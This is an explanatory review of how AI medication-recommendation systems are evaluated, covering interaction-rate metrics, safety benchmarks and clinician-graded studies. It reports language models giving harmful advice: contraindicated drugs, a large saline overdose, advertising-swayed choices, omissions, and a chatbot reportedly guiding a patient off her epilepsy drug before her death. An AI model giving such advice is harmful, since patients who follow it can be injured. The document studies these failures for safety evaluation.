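The age of the interaction data also matters. One version of TWOSIDES includes reports up to 2009 and another includes reports up to 2014, while MIMIC-IV runs to 2022. A drug-level list built from the 2009 version cannot flag any pair that includes apixaban, a widely used blood thinner that went on sale in the United States after 2012.

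### Why doctors' own prescriptions contain flagged pairs

*Medication Recommendation via Dual Molecular Modalities and Multi-Step Enhancement* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a DDI rate of about 6% for the recorded prescriptions in MIMIC-III. The rate was 8.1% in SafeDrug's data and 13.7% in FLAME's, both higher than the rates for drugs picked at random from the same vocabularies. This probably reflects how TWOSIDES was built, rather than Boston's doctors being worse than chance at avoiding interactions. A pair can enter TWOSIDES only if enough people take both drugs, so the database leans towards combinations that doctors use often.

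Doctors prescribe some of the flagged pairs deliberately. Mu and colleagues use aspirin with warfarin as their example of a dangerous combination, because together they raise the risk of bleeding. But cardiologists prescribe both to some patients who have a mechanical heart valve and diseased arteries, when they judge a clot to be the greater danger. They then regularly check how quickly the patient's blood clots and watch for bleeding. Mrs Hale's furosemide and lisinopril are a milder case, since the two together are ordinary treatment for heart failure.

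Other flagged pairs are false signals, like the moxifloxacin one, or involve drugs that were never in the patient's body at the same time. Some are mistakes, where a doctor added a drug without noticing what the patient was already taking. The DDI rate counts all of these alike. Separating them would require reading the charts to find out whether the prescriber knew about the interaction and arranged any monitoring.

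### Harmless drugs lower the rate

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, aspirin and metformin, and only warfarin and aspirin are listed as interacting. One of the three drug pairs is flagged, so the DDI rate is 0.33. A model then adds folic acid and moisturising eye drops, which add no listed interactions. There are now ten pairs, and the rate falls to 0.10. The patient's bleeding risk has not changed, and they have two more medicines to manage.

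With 20 drugs and the same single flagged pair, the rate would be 0.005. Removing a drug can also raise the rate, as when removing metformin from Mrs Hale's list doubled its DDI rate.

This affects real comparisons. The table shows MIMIC-III results from Mu and colleagues, who developed BiMoRec, one of the systems compared. The last column is estimated from the average list length and the DDI rate. The true averages are probably somewhat higher, because lists longer than average add more pairs than shorter ones remove.

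| Model | Average drugs per list | DDI rate | Flagged pairs per list (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.0 | 8.3% | 10 |
| SafeDrug | 19.4 | 6.6% | 12 |
| BiMoRec | 20.4 | 7.1% | 14 |
| COGNet | 27.6 | 8.4% | 31 |

Logistic regression and COGNet have almost the same DDI rate, but COGNet's lists would contain about three times as many flagged pairs per patient. SafeDrug has the lowest rate in the table, but its lists contain slightly more flagged pairs than those of logistic regression. A model could not lower a plain count of flagged pairs by adding drugs to its lists, but the count would penalise any model that recommends drugs for very sick patients, who need more of them. Papers could report the rate, the count and the length of the lists.

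### Should papers report the rate at all?

Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) left the DDI rate out of the main results of *HiRef* because they think it may not be a meaningful measure of safety in this setting. They argue that TWOSIDES rests on statistical associations and that many of the pairs it flags appear in real MIMIC prescriptions, so a model that strictly avoided those pairs would have to contradict what doctors do and would lose accuracy.

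This decision could benefit HiRef, which had the best Jaccard score on MIMIC-IV, 0.499, but the fourth-highest drug-interaction rate of the eleven systems compared, 9.2%. The paper does report the rates in an appendix.

The appendix also reports two modified rates. The first gives more weight to pairs with stronger evidence in TWOSIDES, which barely changes the order of the eleven systems on MIMIC-III. The second ignores every flagged pair that appears in the prescriptions of the test data. This lowers HiRef's rate on MIMIC-III from 7.8% to 0.02%, so more than 99% of the flagged pairs HiRef recommended were pairs that some doctor had also ordered.

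That supports Chok and colleagues' claim that the list conflicts with practice, but the modified rate is far too lenient to replace the original. It ignores a drug pair for all patients if even one patient was prescribed it, including by mistake. Aspirin with warfarin would not be counted for a patient with a bleeding ulcer because a patient with an artificial heart valve had received it.

Their main argument has the same weakness. They treat disagreement with the doctors as evidence against the interaction list, which assumes that the doctors were right. A safety measure that always agreed with the recorded prescription would add nothing to Jaccard. The Stanford results suggest that TWOSIDES contains real interactions as well as false ones, so a model that avoids flagged pairs will avoid some real hazards but lose some accuracy.

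Mu and colleagues argue that some adverse reactions are clinically acceptable and that the lowest possible rate may not give the best treatment. Their system ignores interactions during training while the DDI rate is below 6%, roughly the rate they report for the doctors. Above that, the interaction penalty makes up a growing share of the training error, about a third at 7% and more than half at 8%. This discourages a model from having a much higher DDI rate than the doctors, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous pairs from harmless ones.

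The objection in HiRef seems right when the DDI rate is used to rank systems, since false signals, list length or the filter could easily produce a difference of one or two percentage points. It is a weaker reason to drop the check entirely. Agarwal and colleagues built their exact selection method around a TWOSIDES limit, but they describe the limit as a benchmark signal and state that "safety" in their paper refers only to that constraint. Most papers that report a DDI rate would be more accurate if they included the same statement.

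### Grading severity

One improvement is to count serious interactions more heavily. Jiang and colleagues take interacting drug pairs from DrugBank, a curated database, and weight each one 0.1 if minor, 0.4 if moderate and 1.0 if severe. They add up the weights and divide by the number of pairs in the list.

A list of five drugs contains ten drug pairs. If one such list has four minor interactions and another has a single severe one, their ordinary DDI rates are 0.40 and 0.10, so the list with the severe interaction looks four times safer. Weighting by severity gives scores of 0.04 and 0.10, which correctly rank that list as less safe.

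The weights are a convention, though. With these weights, ten minor interactions count as much as one severe one, but a patient might reasonably prefer ten slight nuisances to one life-threatening bleed. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct whole medical consultations, avoids this trade-off by counting only pairs that its sources label as major or contraindicated. Both measures still divide by the number of pairs, so adding harmless drugs lowers the score. Neither accounts for whether anyone is monitoring the patient, though monitoring makes a severe interaction such as aspirin with warfarin acceptable for some people.

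### Interactions hidden inside drug classes

Benchmarks that group drugs into ATC-3 classes cannot detect interactions between drugs in the same class. Low-dose aspirin for the heart, warfarin and heparin all belong to class B01A. A list of classes contains B01A only once, so aspirin with warfarin does not count as a pair and cannot raise the DDI rate unless the conversion to ATC codes classified the aspirin as a painkiller. Mu and colleagues use a 131-class vocabulary, so their safety measure may miss their own example of a dangerous combination.

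Fan, Li and Zhu's draft describes the general problem that interactions happen between active ingredients, while a drug class can group ingredients with very different risks. The antibiotics clarithromycin and azithromycin share class J01F, and the cholesterol drugs simvastatin and pravastatin share class C10A. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which can then accumulate and destroy muscle, so the two should not be taken together. Azithromycin with pravastatin carries little of this risk. The interaction list has to flag J01F with C10A to catch the dangerous pair, but then a model also loses points for recommending the safer one.

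Fan, Li and Zhu propose to break each recommendation down into its active ingredients and check those in pairs. This would also help with tablets that combine two drugs, since each ingredient can interact separately. But their model recommends ATC-3 classes. Breaking J01F into ingredients produces every antibiotic in the class, so the check would flag clarithromycin whichever antibiotic the doctor intended. An ingredient-level check is only precise if the model names the drug. Fan, Li and Zhu also point out that interaction databases cover only known interactions, so a low rate shows at most that a model avoided known risks.

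### Dangers that involve only one drug

Even a perfect interaction list would miss most of what could go wrong for Mrs Hale. At her second visit she takes furosemide, lisinopril and metformin, and her doctors add levofloxacin for the pneumonia. Levofloxacin can disturb blood sugar in people who take diabetes drugs, so suppose the list flags it with metformin, and also flags furosemide with lisinopril. Two of the six drug pairs are then flagged, a DDI rate of 0.33. If a model recommends amoxicillin instead, the rate falls to 0.17, even though amoxicillin is a penicillin and gives her hives.

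Her third visit offers more examples.

| Problem | Example for Mrs Hale | Effect on the DDI rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Continuing metformin | None, or a fall if it adds unflagged pairs |
| Dose | A preventive dose of heparin for an existing clot | None |
| Duplication | Heparin and enoxaparin together | None with ATC-3 classes, since both are B01A |
| Omission | No heparin | None, or a fall if heparin was in a flagged pair |

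In the extreme case, a model that recommends nothing has no flagged drug pairs, so a DDI rate means little without a measure of whether the patient gets the treatment they need. Jaccard similarity is only a rough substitute for such a measure.

Some newer systems add a separate check against the patient's own conditions, as *RES-MR* does with its personal risk limit. *MedConsultBench* measures the share of recommended drugs that break a rule about the patient, such as the rules against anti-inflammatory painkillers in advanced kidney disease and statins in active liver disease. A rule against metformin in kidney failure could easily be added. Padding the list with drugs that break no rule lowers this score too. One unsuitable drug among three scores 0.33, and one among five scores 0.20.

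Jiang and colleagues use a yes-or-no check, which padding cannot dilute. It marks a drug as contraindicated if the drug acts on a biological target that should be avoided given the patient's diagnoses. This suits drugs that worsen a disease directly, but it would probably miss metformin for Mrs Hale, because the danger comes from her kidneys, not from metformin's target. The evidence for that danger is a laboratory result from this admission. A check based on diagnoses would use that result only if somebody had already made a diagnosis from it.

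## Which errors can harm patients, and how often do models make them?

A prescriber can harm a patient in six main ways: adding an unneeded drug, choosing one that is unsafe for that patient, combining drugs that are dangerous together, prescribing the wrong dose or route, leaving out a needed drug, or stopping a drug unsafely. The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate covers only dangerous combinations.

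Researchers have tested language models for most of these errors, but almost always by measuring potential harm. Experts read a model's advice about an invented or de-identified patient and judge what could happen if somebody followed it. By contrast, Panagioti and colleagues' figure of one patient in 20 measures actual injuries from medicines. Potential harm is probably more common than injury, because prescribers reject some bad advice, pharmacists catch some bad orders, and many patients who get the wrong drug are not harmed.

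### A drug the patient does not need

Every drug has side effects, so a patient who takes one they don't need risks harm for no benefit. If a doctor gave Mrs Hale a sleeping tablet she didn't need, she might fall at night and break a hip. She might also become confused, and a second doctor might mistake the confusion for early dementia and prescribe another drug for it.

GPT-4's lists of 86 drugs per patient suggest that untrained models would add many such drugs, but comparing them with the recorded prescription can't show which extra drugs were unnecessary. A specialist who reads the case can judge that directly. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) used this method on models from the autumn of 2023. They showed each model one worked example, then asked it to write drug regimens for seven invented intensive care patients.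 Seven critical care pharmacists, who didn't know which model had written what, marked each drug "continue" or "discontinue" and gave a reason. They also noted whether the regimen contained anything life-threatening.

The errors per regimen in the table are a typical pharmacist's total for all seven patients, divided by seven.

| Model | Drugs per regimen | Errors per regimen | Drugs with no indication, per regimen | Reviews that found a life-threatening recommendation |
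|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 38.8% |
| Claude 2 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 28.6% |

The four to seven errors per regimen were less serious than they sound. The pharmacists' most common reason for marking an error was "therapy optimization", which covers choices that were not ideal but not necessarily harmful, such as a blood pressure tablet taken twice a day when a once-daily one would do. A typical pharmacist found one overt error across GPT-4's seven regimens and four across Claude 2's. Drugs with no indication were more common, at one or two per regimen.

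The life-threatening recommendations are more worrying, though the percentages are shares of reviews, not of regimens. Seven pharmacists each reviewed seven regimens per model, giving 49 reviews for each. At least one pharmacist saw a threat to life in three of GPT-4's regimens and in every regimen from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Only eight of the 21 reviews of those three GPT-4 regimens reported the threat, so the pharmacists often disagreed about the most serious errors. The models are three years old, so these rates don't describe current ones, and seven patients are too few for precise estimates.

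### Brands and advertisements

Even when a model picks a suitable drug, it may favour one manufacturer's version for no medical reason. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes a study in *Nature Health* by researchers in Osaka and Texas. They collected about 880,000 recommendations from two open models, MedGemma and Llama 4, and three commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each disease and active ingredient, a single product accounted for 97.5% of first choices on average, and the models favoured brand-name products over generics.

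*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a test of language models on more than 177,000 fictional patients and 123 combinations of disease and ingredient, with an average of 5.5 approved products to choose from. The models tended to favour products with high visibility in Google searches and their own Wikipedia pages. In a simulation, following the models' recommendations would have raised annual drug costs by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. When the prompt asked for cheaper or generic products, the models' choices shifted somewhat but still fell on a few products.

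This is not a safety error rate, because every question fixed the active ingredient. A patient who followed the advice would usually have got the same medicine at a higher price. Higher prices can harm patients who skip doses they can't afford, but the study did not measure that.

Advertising could do more damage because it can change which medicine the patient gets. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This does not show how many of those choices were unsuitable for the patient. The risk applies mainly to chatbots that display advertisements beside their answers or read web pages containing them, because a hospital system that reads only the patient's record would not be exposed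 to any.

### A drug that is unsafe for this patient

Contraindicated drugs can injure patients in several ways. The kidneys may fail to clear the drug, as with Mrs Hale's metformin, which can then make the blood dangerously acidic. The immune system may attack the drug, as in a penicillin allergy. The drug's normal effect may also worsen another disease. Carvedilol, for example, protects the heart by blocking the effects of adrenaline, but adrenaline also keeps the airways open, so the drug can set off a severe asthma attack in someone with asthma.

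GPT-4 recommended carvedilol, which is contraindicated in asthma, for a patient with asthma and a past heart attack in *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations*, a 2025 study by Hao, Chen and colleagues. They combined five heart and circulation conditions with five other illnesses and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about each of the 25 combinations ten times in January and February 2024. Five cardiologists then classified every drug the models named. Both models also recommended a contraindicated drug for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients with end-stage kidney disease. Hao and colleagues give the example of dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. In these patients it builds up and can cause serious bleeding.

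GPT-4 had a slightly higher approval rate than GPT-3.5 (86.9% against 85.1%) but recommended contraindicated drugs more often. An approval rate counts all rejected drugs equally, so it can rise even when a model makes more of the most serious errors.

The prompt probably contributed to the errors, because it always asked for the "top 10 medications" and some of these patients have few suitable drugs. A cardiologist could stop at four, but a model that must list ten may well include a harmful one. The prompt also named only the two illnesses, with no test results or other drugs. The study's results are therefore more relevant to how a hurried doctor might use a chatbot than to a system that reads a full record. Newer models with more information still make this kind of error. In RxEval, for example, GPT-5.4 chose a form of heparin for a patient with a documented heparin allergy.

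#### Contraindications in simulated consultations

In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built LAMO, tested the same skill on a much larger scale. They collected drugs' uses, contraindications and interactions from medical websites, then had a language model write conversations between a doctor and a patient, each with a risk built in. The model under test reads the conversation and picks one of three drugs: one unrelated to the illness, one that treats it but is unsafe for this patient, and one that treats it safely. There are 1,063 questions about contraindications and 1,380 about interactions.

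| Model | Correct on contraindications | Correct on interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, the newest of these models, was released in January 2025. It did much better than the others but still got four in ten contraindication questions wrong.

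Patients state a risk outright in some conversations and only imply it in others. Mrs Hale might say "my kidneys have failed", or she might only mention that she spends three mornings a week on a machine at the hospital. Zhao, Xu and colleagues report that models do worse when the risk is implied. That is plausible, since the model has to infer the risk first, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for the two cases, so the size of the difference is unknown.

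The absolute scores are doubtful too. A drug counts as safe if its database entry doesn't list the risk in question, which is weak evidence of safety. The team used GPT-4, not clinicians, to rate the questions for realism and check that the answers were correct. GPT-4 then got only 43% of the contraindication questions right, so either it could recognise correct answers that it couldn't find itself, or its checking was unreliable. The smallest Llama model also beat one almost nine times its size by ten points, which suggests that the questions partly measure something other than medical knowledge.

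### Two drugs that are unsafe together

Some drug combinations are dangerous because one drug raises the blood level of the other, as clarithromycin does with simvastatin. Others are dangerous because both drugs increase the same risk, as aspirin and warfarin do with bleeding.

A combination of three or more drugs can be more dangerous than any pair within it. Suppose Mrs Hale, who takes furosemide and lisinopril, buys ibuprofen for a sore knee. Furosemide reduces the volume of fluid in her blood, lisinopril lowers the pressure inside the kidneys' filters, and ibuprofen narrows the vessels that feed them. Together, the three drugs can stop her kidneys from working. An interaction list that covers only pairs would include three common warnings but would not flag the greater danger of the full combination.

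On the interaction questions in RxSafeBench, every model except DeepSeek-R1 scored below the roughly 33% expected from random choice, so these models favored a wrong answer. That answer was most likely the unsafe drug, because the conversation is written around the complaint it treats. A model that matched the drug to the complaint and ignored the patient's other medicines would pick the unsafe drug nearly every time.

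Zhao, Xu and colleagues interpret the gap between the two columns as a sign that models have more trouble with interactions hidden in the context. The gap could also arise because the interaction database has four times as many entries as the contraindication database, and many of those interactions may be minor. If the "unsafe" drug has only a mild interaction and suits the patient better, a good doctor might choose it and monitor the patient, but the benchmark would mark that choice wrong.

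### The wrong dose or route

Too low a dose leaves the disease untreated, and too high a dose can poison the patient. The route also matters because it determines how fast the drug enters the blood. Doctors often give potassium tablets to people on furosemide, which makes the body lose potassium, but the same amount injected quickly into a vein can stop the heart.

In one example from the intensive care study, one of the 2023 models recommended 250 mL of 23.4% saline for a patient with raised pressure inside the skull. This very concentrated salt solution draws water out of the brain, and doctors typically give 30 mL. The recommended volume contains about 58 grams of salt instead of seven, enough to cause a sharp, potentially fatal rise in blood sodium. The drug, its purpose and its route were correct, so a benchmark that compared only drug names would have counted the recommendation as a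 match.

Tools built for clinicians also make dosing errors. OpenEvidence answers questions by searching the medical literature and writing a summary with its sources, and its maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes their study, which was published in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*.

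When asked about managing a miscarriage, OpenEvidence also summarised research that didn't apply to the question. This kind of error may be harder to catch than a wrong dose. A pharmacist can check a dose against the drug's label in a minute, but the research behind an answer can be genuine and accurately described, so a doctor would have to open it to learn that it concerned a different situation. The study shows that a widely used tool makes such errors, but examples like these can't show how often. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources.

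The only large claims about dosing in current models come from Doximity, a clinical AI company with a commercial interest in the results. In research it released in October 2026, general-use models got medication doses wrong, some dangerously, while Doximity's own new dose-checking tool did better. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, describes the research as Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as the major AI companies move into healthcare. The finding that general models make dosing errors fits the other evidence, but the ranking of Doximity's tool above them deserves less trust until an independent group repeats the test.

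### A needed drug left out

When a prescriber leaves out a needed drug, the untreated disease causes the harm. Without heparin, part of the clot in Mrs Hale's leg could break off, travel to her lungs and kill her. Such harm is easy to overlook because there is no suspect drug to report and the death looks like the natural course of the illness.

The NOHARM benchmark counts these omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. They changed the details to protect patients' privacy and kept 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Physicians also approved ten variants of each case, with details altered in ways that shouldn't affect the advice.

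For each case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that a doctor should take (rated 7 or more) is an error, as is recommending one that a doctor should not take (rated 3 or less). Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate that the error would be severely harmful, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A language model then compared each system's free-text answer with the list, and its judgments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

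Wu and colleagues ran the main tests in May and June 2026 on 20 language models and four clinical tools that, like OpenEvidence, search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were harmful recommendations.

The team also scored an imaginary response that recommends nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such a response can err only by omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must include an action that all three physicians considered essential. The worst model's severe errors were probably mostly omissions, so it seems to have missed an essential action in about half or more of these cases. The best system did so in fewer than one in ten.

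The actions include tests, referrals, counselling and follow-up as well as drugs. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The scoring was also strict, because an action that an answer implied but didn't spell out often counted as missing. NOHARM shows that a test checking only for dangerous recommendations would miss most of the severe potential harm, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of severe *prescribing* errors are missing drugs.

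NOHARM is also lenient about doses, giving half credit to an answer with the right drug but a different dose or duration. If a case's list of actions doesn't include an overdose as a separate harmful option, a response like the 250 mL of saline might earn points.

The harmful recommendations can also be serious. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, calling her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her drugs to dampen the reaction and then a slower infusion, partly because she wanted to continue. Its answer included monitoring and a warning about a worse reaction, so a hurried reader could mistake it for careful advice.

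All the models scored lower on the altered cases than on the originals, although the correct advice was the same for both. Adding an irrelevant past illness could change what a model recommended, and longitudinal records contain many such illnesses.

#### Are the clinical tools safer?

In NOHARM, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outperformed the best general models. However, Dennstädt, in *Medicine: Leading LLMs clearly outperform specialized small language models*, reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

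How researchers put the question may explain part of this. In NOHARM, an instruction to be complete improved the general models' answers and made the clinical tools' answers worse. Wherever both methods were available, answers also scored lower when the team typed cases into a product by hand than when it connected by software. A hospital that wants to know which tool is safer for its own doctors would have to test the tools the way its doctors use them.

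#### Doctors leave things out as well

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. The physicians could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resources they liked, including AI, for two. They wrote better plans in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm that didn't.

The physicians nevertheless left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its suggestions would have given their plans higher scores than either the plans they wrote or GPT-5.4's answers. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, so most seem to have asked only once. But a physician who accepted everything without reading it would also accept the harmful suggestions. The study's scores also come from written plans that nobody used to treat patients.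 Wu and colleagues state that their harm rates are indicators for this set of cases, not rates of real events.

The cases are also from outpatient care and mostly of low urgency. Omissions could well account for a smaller share of the risk in an intensive care unit, where patients receive many powerful drugs at once.

### A drug stopped unsafely

Stopping a drug can bring back the disease it was controlling, sometimes worse than before. People who suddenly stop an epilepsy drug can have more seizures, and people who suddenly stop certain heart drugs can have chest pain or a heart attack. Doctors need a plan even when stopping is the right decision. Mrs Hale's doctors were right to stop metformin, but her blood sugar would have climbed without insulin in its place.

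Researchers have measured this error least, because the usual benchmarks and RxEval leave it out. A review of a patient's existing drugs can include it, which is one reason to pay attention to the failures that clinicians found in Normand and colleagues' test on NHS records.

The best-known case is the reported death of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who used ChatGPT for advice about her medicines. According to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times), ChatGPT helped her reduce lamotrigine, which was controlling her seizures, from 400 mg towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper that the plan was unsafe and could trigger seizures. She died in 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

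Her parents have sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing the drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has yet tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The cause of a single death is hard to prove because people with severe epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medicine. But uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor, and the drug was meant to prevent them.

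Wan's death is the only case in this section in which a real person was harmed. She was a patient using a general chatbot, not a system that reads hospital records, and no prescriber or pharmacist checked its advice before she acted on it. We can't estimate a rate of harm from her case, because nobody knows how many people have changed their medicines on a chatbot's advice, or how many of them were better or worse off.

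## What did clinicians find when models assessed real patients?

Unlike the tidy files of invented patients, real records contain stale entries, gaps, and drugs supplied by other clinics. In several recent studies, researchers ran language models on real records retrospectively, so none of the advice reached a patient. They compared the advice with clinicians' judgement or with rules that doctors had written.

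The most detailed of these studies, by Normand and colleagues, uses general-practice records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The model reviews the drugs a patient already takes and proposes any changes.

### How the NHS study chose and graded its patients

The record system covers 2,125,549 adults. The researchers set aside 200,000 for testing and picked 300 in three groups of 100. Patients in the first group had prescriptions that broke at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule that lets a computer spot a known kind of error, such as a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. The second group resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with the practice, but their prescriptions had broken no rule. For the third group, the researchers ran the model on other patients with no broken rules, then drew 50 whom it flagged for intervention and 50 whom it did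 not. They later dropped 23 patients with poor data, which left 277. These patients are more complicated than those in a typical practice, so the study's percentages apply to this mix.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It ran inside a secure research environment, so no records had to leave. It received each record as text in date order and had no access to a drug reference or guidelines. It had to cite evidence from the record for each problem it reported.

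The researchers had hoped to grade the system against codes in the patients' records, which showed whether staff had found a problem in past medication reviews. But patients' drugs changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so the codes were useless for grading. Instead, an experienced clinician who had no part in building the system graded its answers.

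| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem that needed intervention | 206 |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
| Model found every problem and added no false ones | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right intervention | 71 |

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its whole answer was right for only 71 of them, about a third. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem. Adding the 59 patients it correctly did not flag gives 130 of 277, or 46.9%, which is the study's main result.

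Most of the other answers were partly right. In 57 patients the model reported both real and false problems, and in 28 it reported only real problems but missed some. When it found every problem, it proposed a partly suitable intervention for 46 patients and a wrong one for four.

The model did much better on errors that a rule can describe. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed the error that a safety indicator had flagged. The model found that error in 43 of them and proposed a suitable remedy for 40. This is an easier test, because the model's other findings about those patients didn't count, but the difference is large enough to matter. Much of the model's difficulty came from patients whose problems no predefined rule covers.

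### Five ways the advice went wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds.

Overconfidence accounted for 51 failures. In 42 of them, the model recommended a change when it should first have asked for more information. One 32-year-old woman was taking the combined contraceptive pill and had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier. The model advised her to stop the pill at once, although the pregnancy might have ended. Another patient took methotrexate for a rheumatological disease along with naproxen, a painkiller that can interact with it. The model advised withholding the methotrexate, which could have brought the disease back, whereas the clinician would have called the rheumatologist. In the other nine, the model overlooked a hazard, such as a missing prescription for folic acid, which protects patients from some of methotrexate's side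 effects.

The researchers' instructions probably encouraged this. They asked for specific actions and ruled out vague advice, as well as referring a patient to a specialist without saying what should happen next. Their example of a correct intervention began "Stop verapamil immediately". The one failure in the study that could have caused severe harm was the same advice, given for a 76-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Verapamil was a poor choice given her heart failure, but it may have been controlling her heart rate, and the clinician wanted to know why she took it and find a safer alternative first. The example may have contributed to the error, but one case can't show that it did.

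In 49 failures, the model applied guidelines without regard to the patient. For example, a frail woman of 80 with heart disease, heart failure and kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, but the clinician thought it had been sensible to withdraw them near the end of life. In another case, a man of 87 with dementia was receiving palliative care, and the model did not flag his simvastatin, a drug that people take to prevent heart attacks years ahead.

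**Ignorance of local practice (30 failures).** A 56-year-old woman was prescribed 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet, even though the researchers had warned it in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

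In another case, the general-practice record of a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes listed no insulin, and the model recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes can't survive long without insulin, so she must have been getting it elsewhere, probably from a hospital clinic. A doctor who followed the advice without asking her could have prescribed a second supply.

Some of these cases required only careful reading, not local knowledge. For example, a 95-year-old man's record listed two closely related blood pressure drugs, and the model warned of a dangerous duplication. But a note in the record explained that he would take one only until the other was back in stock.

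**Factual errors** accounted for 25 failures (14%). The model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three patients. It said the drug contained clopidogrel (which prevents clots) in one, was a calcium channel blocker in another and was an opioid in the third. It also treated painkilling gels like tablets, although far less of the drug enters the blood through the skin. In 11 patients it applied a threshold that contradicts UK guidelines. Looking up brands in an official drug dictionary would prevent the brand errors.

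**Unsafe sequences of steps** accounted for 23 failures, in which the model had the right goal but recommended a dangerous way of reaching it. For one patient with type 2 diabetes, advanced kidney disease and high blood sugar, it recommended stopping metformin but suggested no replacement. It advised a 27-year-old woman to stop a contraceptive that her weight made less reliable and to discuss alternatives afterwards, which would have left her with no contraception in between. Its advice would have made four patients abruptly stop a drug that needs to be reduced gradually.

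Normand and colleagues conclude that errors of context outnumber errors of fact by six to one, and that giving models more medical knowledge won't solve the main problem. The cases support the general point, but the ratio depends on how the researchers drew their categories. For example, they count a case involving a 3.75 mg ramipril tablet, which doesn't exist, and one involving the need to reduce amitriptyline slowly as errors of context, though both involve medical facts. Overconfidence and unsafe sequences are also hard to separate, since half the unsafe-sequence failures involved acting before gathering information.

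#### How much harm the advice could have done

A clinician also graded each failure by the harm likely to follow if someone followed the advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5%, and moderate harm, meaning further treatment or lasting injury, from 7.5%. One failure, the verapamil case, could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause a death. Roughly a dozen of the 277 patients would therefore have faced moderate harm or worse.

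That result is fairly reassuring for a system that gets something wrong half the time, but it partly reflects the task. These patients were mostly stable and living at home, and someone usually has time to notice a poor change to a long-term drug. Normand and colleagues warn that the low harm grades may not carry over to emergency prescribing.

### How far to trust the grades

The clinician first saw each patient's record without the model's analysis, but only to decide whether the record held enough information. The clinician then did the grading with the analysis alongside the record. People who have already read an answer tend to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. The perfect detection rate is the figure most exposed to this effect, because the clinician never had to find a problem unaided. If both the model and the clinician missed a problem, the study counted the patient as correctly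 left alone.

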